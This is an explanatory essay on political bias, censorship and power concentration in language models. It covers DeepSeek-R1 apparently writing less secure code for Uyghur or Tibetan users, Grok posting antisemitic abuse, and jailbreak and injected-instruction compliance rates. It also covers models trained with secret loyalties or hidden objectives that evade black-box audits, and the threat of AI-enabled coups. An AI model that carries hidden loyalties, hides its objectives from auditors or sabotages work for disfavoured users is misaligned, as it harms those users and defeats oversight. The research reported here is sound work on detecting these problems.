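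The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42 percent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism alone and removed posts that might bring people together. The models still refused a lot of criticism, and misunderstanding doesn't explain it, because three of the four could tell such criticism from mobilisation about 95 percent of the time when asked to classify it. One explanation is that a company risks punishment for letting through a banned answer and loses little by refusing a permitted one.

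The models refused outright less often in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. But 23 percent of the Chinese-language answers deflected the question, compared with 2 percent in English, so a test that counts only refusals would miss much of the control.

Liu and colleagues cannot say which stage of development produced the pattern, and in their preprint they found no statistically reliable difference between Chinese and American models in overall political refusals. The evidence from changing the place names is much stronger, because it compares each model with itself.

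Some Russian models are also more restrictive in their home language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian.

### Foreign governments and American models

The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more often when a request concerned China, although no Chinese regulator supervises them. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found a similar pattern in ten commercial models. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country that restricts such speech, and 14 percent when the target was in a freer country.

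Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. The Board ran its tests from Australia, where either flyer would be legal. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a developer can avoid this behaviour. The refusals may come from caution about local law, which came up in some models' answers or reasoning. But they still restrict people whom the foreign government has no power to silence.

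A government can also influence models through the text it publishes. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of a large public training dataset that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time, so they had probably been trained on the material.

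To test the effect, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on three kinds of Chinese text: news that the state had scripted, other news from state-controlled media, and ordinary web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably to the government than the original model did in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made it more favourable, but by less.

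Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons, according to the paper's companion website. This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because Chinese-language text might be more favourable to China even without state control. A comparison across 37 countries found the same tendency where the press is less free, though that is only a correlation.

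Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. A propaganda department writes for its own citizens, a developer collects as much text as it can, and the model learns the slant. But a government that knows this has a reason to publish more. Messing, a co-author of the paper, has since found that newer models complete state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study did.

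It is less clear how much of the slant in finished models comes from data. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found that models' assessments of political figures vary with both the developer and the language of the question. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon (2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to respond, and treats the language of the question as an amplifier. Data and post-training could both matter. The language of the question seems to better explain how favourable an answer is, while the developer's country seems to better explain whether a model answers at all.

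### An American evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST (2025) says in its summary that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

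The percentages behind the ratio are fairly small. DeepSeek's V3.1 model matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The security news site iHLS reports that the test had 190 questions, so that would be about ten answers in English and 23 in Chinese.

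This evaluation was written by a rival government, which had decided in advance what to look for. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of whether Chinese models follow state narratives, and that the evaluation report refers to these models as "adversary AI". A test for Beijing's narratives alone can't detect a slant towards Washington. The evaluators also had to decide which statements were misleading.

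The finding about slant is nevertheless credible, because Pan and Xu reached a similar conclusion with different questions. CAISI has also published results favourable to a Chinese developer. In 2026, NIST judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released.

The evaluation's most alarming results were about security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had planted in an agent's task. These faults are serious, but they don't show loyalty to Beijing, because an attacker could exploit them against a Chinese company just as easily.

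### The American order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second prohibits suppliers from steering answers towards what the order calls ideological dogmas, and its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the text of the order, requires new contracts to include these principles and makes suppliers liable for the cost of removing a model that breaks them.

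The budget office followed in December with a memorandum to agency heads. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) extended the policy and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review existing contracts. The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests, and encourages but doesn't require compliance for national security systems, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

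The American order applies much more narrowly than the Chinese rules. A developer that doesn't sell to the federal government can ignore it, and one that does may still offer the public a different model. But maintaining two versions is expensive, so a supplier might give everyone the version that satisfies the government. The next administration could demand a different kind of neutrality, and the model's answers would change with the party in power.

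It is much harder to establish how far suppliers changed their models. The order tells officials to give suppliers latitude in how they comply, and suppliers can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing a model's instructions or evaluations. A supplier could therefore comply by producing new paperwork, adding a few lines of instructions or retraining the model, and these would affect the model very differently. The guidance directs suppliers to measure political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. But Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

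Anthropic, for example, reports a score of 94 percent on its own test of Claude's political even-handedness. The company might have wanted such a test anyway, because it sells to customers of all political views. To find out whether the order changed a model's answers, researchers would need to ask the same questions of versions from before and after the order, and of the versions that other customers use. Without this comparison, the order is good evidence that a government tried to shape models' values, but not that it succeeded.

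### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk has long complained that other companies' chatbots are too left-wing, and he promoted Grok, xAI's chatbot, as an alternative. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a genocide against white South Africans in unrelated conversations on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation.

A second episode began over the July holiday weekend, when xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt, the standing text that guides every answer. The instruction was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse. xAI deleted the instruction the same day.

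xAI apologised and blamed an update to software upstream of the chatbot. It said that old code had made Grok imitate users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours, and that the underlying language model wasn't at fault (KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the statement). The Decoder describes the old code as an outdated instruction that also told Grok to be politically incorrect. But an instruction that xAI added over the weekend and removed on Tuesday would have been active for longer than 16 hours. Perhaps there were two similar instructions, and only the older one told Grok to copy the tone of the posts around it. Outsiders can't check this without xAI's internal records.

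Musk also pointed to the training data. In a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote, in stronger language, that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense. If he is right about the data, an owner who wants a conservative chatbot has to counteract what the model has learned, and a crude instruction can overcorrect. A New York Times test that summer found that by July 11, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of 41 political questions, but to the left on about a third.

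The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its maker, and changed the instructions to discourage this. Users could see the searches, so the loyalty wasn't secret, but the case shows that a model can come to favour its owner without anyone asking it to.

In July, Grok was briefly hostile, not just slanted, when it posted abuse of Jews to a large audience. The evidence for this is strong because the posts were public. The cause is less certain. Political conflict probably contributed, since instructions to defy conventional opinion would make little sense without it. Market rivalry may have contributed too, because xAI marketed Grok as different from its competitors.

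### DeepSeek's code for groups that Beijing dislikes

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure software when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, even if they had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, such as handling a database or a payment. The researchers added phrases to the system prompt saying whom the code was for, making 121 versions, including one with no added phrase. They ran every task five times with each version, which produced 30,250 answers per model. They used the downloadable DeepSeek-R1 model, without the filters in DeepSeek's app.

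Without the extra phrases, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. A Western open model did so 16 percent of the time, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". The company says that mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

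In another test, the website R1 built for a Uyghur community had no working access control, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' personal data. The company repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for football fans had flaws too, but much milder ones.

The 27.2 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because each combination produced only 250 answers. Of those, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 3 percent of the time. With 120 combinations compared with the baseline, we would expect three or four such gaps even if the phrases had no effect. CrowdStrike's report gives an exact rate for only one combination. Pooling all the prompts that mention Tibet and publishing the rates for each phrase would be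 a much better test.

The grading adds some doubt. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. But the grading model could create one if it graded code more harshly for containing words like "Falun Gong", and CrowdStrike doesn't say how it guarded against that.

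CrowdStrike also sells protection against security threats and gains customers when companies worry about AI-written code, which is a reason to check its result but not to dismiss it. A smaller version of R1 showed the same pattern, often more strongly, but CrowdStrike ran that test too. No independent team appears to have published a replication, although anyone with enough computing power could attempt one. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) summarises an earlier account of the research, which reported nearly twice as many flaws for some groups. That is well above the 43 percent in the later report, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on the tasks.

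### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to sabotage software for Beijing's opponents. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, and that the model came to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, which made its work worse. Researchers have seen a related effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Trade-press coverage leans more towards deliberate sabotage, with VentureBeat writing that DeepSeek is "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese rules.

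The details fit a side effect better than sabotage. In one example, R1's code for a Tibetan bank wasn't valid, which makes it useless for sabotage because the customer would notice before installing it. A saboteur would also want a particular weakness that an attacker could find again, whereas R1 produced an assortment of common mistakes. The earlier account included the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code, and Beijing has no special reason to sabotage that group. A model that had learned a negative association with any group its training text describes as dangerous might well write worse code for it.

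R1 may instead have learned from poorer examples of code that mention Tibet, or long and unusual prompts may have made its code worse. CrowdStrike partly addressed the second possibility by including neutral phrases, such as "for a healthcare provider". A useful next step would be to test R1 1776, a version that the American company Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship. If it wrote equally secure code for everyone, the political training would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the cause would probably be the original data.

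The refusals are stronger evidence that political training reached R1's weights. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases its written reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive and a plan for the whole program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had removed the outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. Users can at least see a refusal and switch to another model.

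The insecure code would be worse because its users might trust it. If CrowdStrike's result is right, a Uyghur organisation using R1 would be more exposed to attack than a football club using it. R1 would then be hostile in its effects, even if nobody at DeepSeek intended this. The evidence so far is one vendor's experiment with a model from January 2025, and CrowdStrike does not report any organisation being harmed by installing the code.

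## AI-assisted coups and the concentration of power

DeepSeek probably didn't intend its model to write unsafe code for Uyghurs or Tibetans. But a developer could deliberately give a model a secret loyalty, and a ruler with enough loyal models might no longer need people to keep him in power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research institute Forethought. Rivalry can increase the danger by giving armies and companies a reason to hand work to AI quickly, but it can also reduce it, because a coup is most likely to succeed if nobody else has comparable AI.

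AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, introduces Davidson as a researcher on takeoff speeds, meaning how fast AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, who has more recently studied coups. The two subjects are closely connected, because the argument for coups is much stronger if that change takes months than if it takes decades. The argument has four premises:

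1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and researchers whose cooperation they need.
3. A few people may control the strongest systems.
4. Those systems could be loyal to the people who control them, openly or secretly.

If all four hold, a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy.

### Why a coup needs people

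In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them carried out their orders half-heartedly, enough lawmakers got into the building to vote against martial law, and it was over in about six hours. Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders' dependence on other people's cooperation spreads power through every society. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his policies and a workforce to pay for both.

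Rulers' need for human cooperation gives less protection than it may seem to, because they need active help from only some people and passivity from most of the others. Many coups have succeeded with a small part of an army because the rest waited to see who would win. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations without giving most North Koreans any say. AI would matter first by replacing the active helpers.

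The most serious objection is that AI can't replace public consent. A government that few people accept has to deal with strikes, tax evasion and sabotage, and the robots guarding parliament don't do the strikers' work. Davidson and colleagues reply that sufficiently advanced AI would replace the strikers as well as the soldiers. That is true only if AI can run most of the economy, which is much harder than helping somebody to seize a capital. A coup at an early stage of automation might therefore succeed at first but fail within a year.

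### Replacing soldiers, officials and researchers

Militaries adopt new equipment slowly. The United States chose the maker of its F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. No army has robots that could replace its infantry, and generals have strong reason to resist buying systems that would replace them.

Davidson and colleagues answer that a plotter needn't replace the whole army. If a few battalions have been enough for past coups, an equivalent force of autonomous weapons might be enough for a future one, provided the other forces stay out. They also expect military competition to push governments to automate faster than those governments would like, which would be an example of distortion.

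The objection that adoption will be slow is much weaker for office work, which doesn't need robots. An official can obstruct a coup by refusing to draw up a list of opponents to arrest, but a language model could draw up the list instead. Researchers can also be an obstacle. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The staff could decide who ran the company because it needed their labour, and they could have made the same threat against a chief executive who was planning something terrible. If AI systems did most of the research, a threat to resign would be much less effective.

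### Who controls the strongest systems

Competition between developers is the obvious reason to doubt that a few people could gain control. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, and anyone can download capable open models. If one company's leaders turned their systems against the public, the other companies could offer their own systems to the legislature, the courts and the loyal part of the army.

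How well open models can limit a leader's power depends on takeoff speed. At today's pace, a six-month lead amounts to six months of progress. If AI systems do the research and it goes ten times as fast, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. An open model that is a year behind would then be far out of date. Even an equally good open model would be of limited use to people with few chips to run it on. A government with a million chips can run 100 times as many copies as a group of citizens with 10,000.

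Researchers disagree about how long such a lead would last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If both views are right, one state couldn't easily use AI to rule the others. Rendall and colleagues think a decisive advantage would replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. They warn that an AI system outside human control might end up at the top.

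Foreign rivals give little protection against a domestic coup. A president who wanted to abolish elections would need to overpower his own citizens, but he would not need to overcome China's nuclear deterrent. The relevant competitors are the other AI developers in his country, and he may have legal powers over all of them.

### Open and secret loyalty

American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and they may refuse a manifestly illegal order. An openly loyal AI system that simply obeys whoever is at the top removes that possibility of refusal without any change in the law. Such a system might look like ordinary military discipline, because soldiers obey their superiors and an army could reasonably ask for AI that does too.

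Constitutions, courts and legislatures are the usual safeguards against a seizure of power, and they have survived many ambitious leaders. They depend on people to enforce them. A court, for example, has no troops and relies on officials and soldiers to act on its rulings. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend building checks into AI systems as well, including rules that forbid AI to assist in a coup. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

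These recommendations conflict with the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", since a model that rarely refuses would also be more likely to help an officer carry out an illegal order. A legislature, rather than a company's executives, could set the limits through a short public list of things that no government AI system may help with, such as preventing an election. Somebody would still have to interpret the list in a crisis, when both sides would claim to be defending the constitution.

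A secretly loyal system would evade such a list by appearing to follow it. Davidson and colleagues imagine a developer's leaders training models to serve them covertly. The models pass their tests, and the army installs them. As models help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, until one person had hidden influence over most of the systems in use.

An AI-assisted coup would be hard to plan in secret today, since dozens of people work on a frontier model and any of them could notice something odd or talk to a journalist. Automating their work would weaken this protection because fewer people would see what was being done. But once the plotter has dismissed the people who could have checked his AI systems, he can only use other AI systems to check whether they are loyal to him. If they are misaligned, he will have seized power for them instead of himself. This risk might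 deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have begun to plant loyalties in models to test whether auditors can detect them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave three sizes of the open model Qwen a hidden loyalty to one politician. The model encouraged users who already held extreme views to act on them, even through violence or sabotage, when doing so would help that politician. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

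The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations that should have triggered it, at all three sizes. When the researchers substituted a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations. They then audited the models from the outside, as a customer or a regulator without access to the company's files might have to. They used five methods of questioning, took 30 answers for each method and model, and varied what the auditor knew:

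| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the condition that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on method and model |

The 17 percent is five answers out of 30, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the zero results held for every method and every trained model. Petri, the automated auditor that Rinehart cites as evidence of progress, did little better with the same information. When its instructions included both the politician and the condition, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 percent of 20 conversations with each model. However, an untrained copy of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, so one suspicious answer doesn't prove that a model was trained to be loyal.

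An auditor could test every pairing of a plausible beneficiary with a candidate trigger and look for the one that stands out. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 triggers and 20 conversations per pair, this would take 200,000 conversations, and the right trigger might not be among the 50.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty into a larger set of harmless ones, then had another AI model rate 100 randomly chosen conversations. When one in eight came from the loyalty set, the rater gave seven conversations its highest level of concern, five of them correctly. When about one in 32 came from that set, it gave three conversations the top rating, one of them correctly. The sample would have contained only about three loyalty conversations, so the rater still found roughly a third of them. A single correct flag can be enough to start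 an investigation. But whoever planted the loyalty may also control the data that auditors see, and the researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested many more models and a wider range of hidden behaviour. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 one of 14 quirks, then trained it not to confess the quirk. One quirk was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of its investigations, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. The success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the rate was 51 percent for the easiest group and 22 percent for the hardest.

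Sheshadri and colleagues report these rates for all the quirks together, and some, such as constant flattery, are much easier to spot than a geopolitical preference. In another quirk, which resembled loyalty to a company, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this quirk by ordinary questioning. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions when it used a tool that made the model write both sides of the conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked for Anthropic.

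Auditors with more access have done better. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

We can't infer from these results how a loyalty in a frontier model would behave. The researchers added their loyalties with a short period of extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops throughout training. A loyalty useful in a coup would also have to work in many unforeseen situations, whereas the Qwen models' loyalty was narrow and still failed to appear in three out of ten test conversations. Stronger auditors may do better than the agent in *AuditBench*, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. But an auditor who can only talk to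 a finished model will probably miss a loyalty. The most promising check needs the training data, which developers guard from competitors.

### A slower route through the economy

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of national income and consumer spending about 70 percent of the economy. Firms have to please people to get their labour and money, and states need their taxes and military service. If AI did most of the work, firms and states would have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

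Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for those that live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't tax its citizens has less need to bargain with them, and it can use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Drago and Laine (2025) call the AI version "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many oil producers.

Schooling shows how the incentive could change. Suppose that educating one child costs a state $10,000 and raises the taxes she pays by $1,000 a year over 40 years of work. Ignoring interest, the state gets back $40,000, so even a selfish ruler would build schools. If automation reduces the gain to $100 a year, the state gets back only $4,000, and only a ruler who cares about the child, or needs her parents' votes, would pay for her schooling.

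The slow route also makes a coup easier, because people whose work nobody needs can't threaten to strike. Drago and Laine worry mostly that the people who own the AI will end up in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power might pass to the AI systems themselves, as owners delegate decisions that are too fast and complicated for people to follow.

Rivalry speeds up the replacement of workers with AI but isn't necessary for it. A monopolist would also replace an accountant with software that does the same work for a tenth of the money. Competition matters more for human supervision. A firm might want a person to approve each large decision but drop the requirement because its competitors decide faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the same pressure from other states.

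### The economic objections

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, computing power will be limited, so it makes sense to use AI where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. This implies that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't determine their wages. If computing power costing $2 an hour can do a job as well as a person, no employer will pay a person much more than $2 an hour, which won't cover the rent. People would do better in work where customers specifically want a human being, such as nursing or live music, which might employ a great many people.

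Rising wages wouldn't show that the transition is harmless either, because the early years of a harmless transition and a disastrous one could look much the same. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

A government could solve the problem of income by taxing AI profits and sharing them out, or by giving every citizen shares in the companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden onto the state, because citizens who live on its payments depend on it more than it depends on them. They also argue that states, markets and culture may not keep each other in check, because each can influence the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both law and public opinion.

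The treatment of pensioners is a good objection to this argument. They do little paid work, and in many democracies they receive far more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians treat them with great care because they vote. If votes protect pensioners, they might protect everyone else after automation. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and they rely on soldiers and officials who would resist a government that cancelled elections. We have never seen a democracy in which nearly the whole electorate was economically dispensable.

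The evidence on oil is mixed too. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that resource wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the income. If they are right, strong institutions and how the profits are divided matter more than the resource itself. AI profits now go mainly to companies, so a government would suffer a resource curse only to the extent that it came to depend on those profits for revenue.

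All these accounts also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out. If AI stopped improving with half of today's tasks automated, employers and governments would still need people for the other half, and many of the incentives that protect people would survive. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

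### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer, and for them the economic problem is worse. An oil state at least collects the money from its oil. The Philippines has well over a million people working in call centres and other outsourced services. If a foreign client replaces $100 of Filipino wages with a $20 subscription to an American AI company, the worker loses the wages, the Philippine government loses the tax on them, and the AI company's profit is taxable in the United States, if it is taxed at all. The Philippine government would have less money to distribute when more people needed it.

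These countries would also be running their ministries, and perhaps their armies, on systems that somebody else trained. They can't inspect the training data of a closed American model. With an open Chinese model they can at least examine the weights and run it on their own computers, but the experiments with secret loyalties suggest that this alone wouldn't reveal much. A government could reduce the danger by having models from different countries check each other's work, since developers in California and Hangzhou are unlikely to have planted the same loyalty.

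A country with no AI developer of its own could still have an AI-assisted coup. Its president could buy autonomous weapons and surveillance software abroad, and a supplier eager for customers might ask few questions. Small countries have some bargaining power where they control something developers need. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, and other countries have minerals, cheap electricity or sites for data centres. They would probably get more for these by negotiating together, and could ask for guaranteed access to AI systems and the right to audit them, as well as money.

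### Five firms, two firms or one project

The remedies for racing and for concentrated power conflict. In most versions of the 2013 race model, having fewer teams lowers the risk of disaster, so a single team would be safest. But Davidson and colleagues consider a single project far ahead of everyone else close to the worst case.

Invented numbers can illustrate how a country might choose between five competing firms, two firms and a single public project. In this example, racing has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster with five firms and a 15 percent chance with two, while the single project has a 5 percent chance of causing one by mistake. Each developer also has a 4 percent chance of capture, meaning that its leaders or a few insiders secretly make its systems serve them. A captured developer has a 5 percent chance of seizing power if it has four rivals, 30 percent if it has one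 and 90 percent if it has none.

Finally, each developer has a 10 percent chance of a fault or sabotage that disables all its systems, and there is a 5 percent chance of a shared failure, such as a flaw in the chips they all use.

| | Five firms | Two firms | One public project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster from racing | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| At least one developer captured | 18.5% | 7.8% | 4% |
| Captured developer seizes power | 0.9% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
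| Every system fails | 5% | 6% | 14.5% |

Having more developers raises the chance that one of them is captured, because there are more leaders to be tempted and more insiders to watch, but it also makes a capture less likely to matter. The second developer provides nearly all the protection that extra developers offer against a general failure. The other three add little because they share chips, methods and often training data with the first two.

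If we count only disasters and seizures of power, the public project looks best, with a risk of about 9 percent, compared with 17 percent for two firms and 21 percent for five. But this result depends heavily on the assumed 4 percent chance that the project is captured. A public project would be a much bigger prize than any one firm, and a president might capture it just by appointing its director. If the chance of capture is above about 14 percent, two firms are safer. If a foreign race keeps the project hurrying and raises its risk of disaster from 5 to 12 percent, that threshold falls to about 6 percent.

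So the case for a single project is strongest where the government is well controlled and no foreign rival is close. A country with a less trustworthy government, or one that would be racing another country anyway, would accept the danger of concentration for only a small reduction in racing. Davidson and colleagues argue for a similar position, advising governments to avoid centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any project they do create.

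A government can choose more than the number of developers. Two firms under a common rule on speed could be nearly as slow as one project and still expose each other. A single project could also give the legislature, the courts and opposition parties access to the same models as the president, in line with Davidson and colleagues' recommendation to share the strongest systems widely. Complete openness does as well as a common rule in Gan's model, but it would also give the strongest systems to anyone who wanted to build a weapon with them.

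### A joint international project

Several countries could build the most advanced AI together and agree not to build it separately. This would address the race between countries, which a national project leaves in place. No participant would need to fear that another was secretly ahead, and the project could pause for a year of safety work without any of them falling behind. Its members would watch one another, so a single president couldn't capture it just by appointing a director. Countries without frontier developers would have a stronger claim than they do now to a share of the profits and a vote on how people use the systems.

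Two organisations offer precedents for parts of this, though neither made anything that could overthrow a government. European states have run the physics laboratory CERN together since 1954. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to operate communications satellites, and weighted the votes so that the United States, which had the technology, at first held a majority. That arrangement got a global system built quickly, which equal votes might not have done.

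The main argument against a joint project is that it would concentrate power more than any other arrangement. If it went wrong, no rival would exist to resist it or offer a working alternative. Intelligence services would also have a single target worth almost any effort, and they could try to recruit from its staff, who would come from many countries.

Voting rules can reduce the danger of abuse, but they also make useful decisions harder. Suppose five member states vote on every major use of the systems, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of supporting an abusive proposal and an 80 percent chance of supporting a good one. If three votes are enough, about 6 percent of abusive proposals pass and 94 percent of good ones. If the vote must be unanimous, almost no abusive proposals pass, but only a third of the good ones do. Allied governments also don't vote independently, since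 three of them might want the same unfair advantage over everybody outside the group.

Votes also offer little protection if one member can ignore them. The government hosting the computers, for example, could send soldiers to take them. The members could spread the data centres over several countries so that none of them could run the strongest model alone, but this would make the work slower and more expensive. The project would also need to include every state that could build such systems by itself, because without either the United States or China it would be another competitor in the race.

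## The rivalry between the United States and China

No court could make the United States or China keep a promise to limit its AI systems, so an agreement between them would last only while each side preferred keeping it to breaking it. The third step of the claim, that no agreement would be binding, therefore needs little further argument. The first step, that being ahead is worth a great deal to each party, is easier to dispute because the two governments describe the benefits of being ahead very differently.

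### Is it one race?

President Trump's view, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November he repeated the slogan but replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, his preferred name for the technology. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also ranked America first and China second. The idea predates his return to office. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

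Beijing does not describe a point at which the AI race would be won. In September a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports the spokesman's reply that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported Trump's slogan without making a similar boast for China. It cited a Chinese trade scholar, Cui Fan, who thought the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own lead.

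Public statements are weak evidence of what either government plans. A country that is behind the United States has good reason to play down a race, because alarm in Washington tends to bring tighter limits on what that country can buy.

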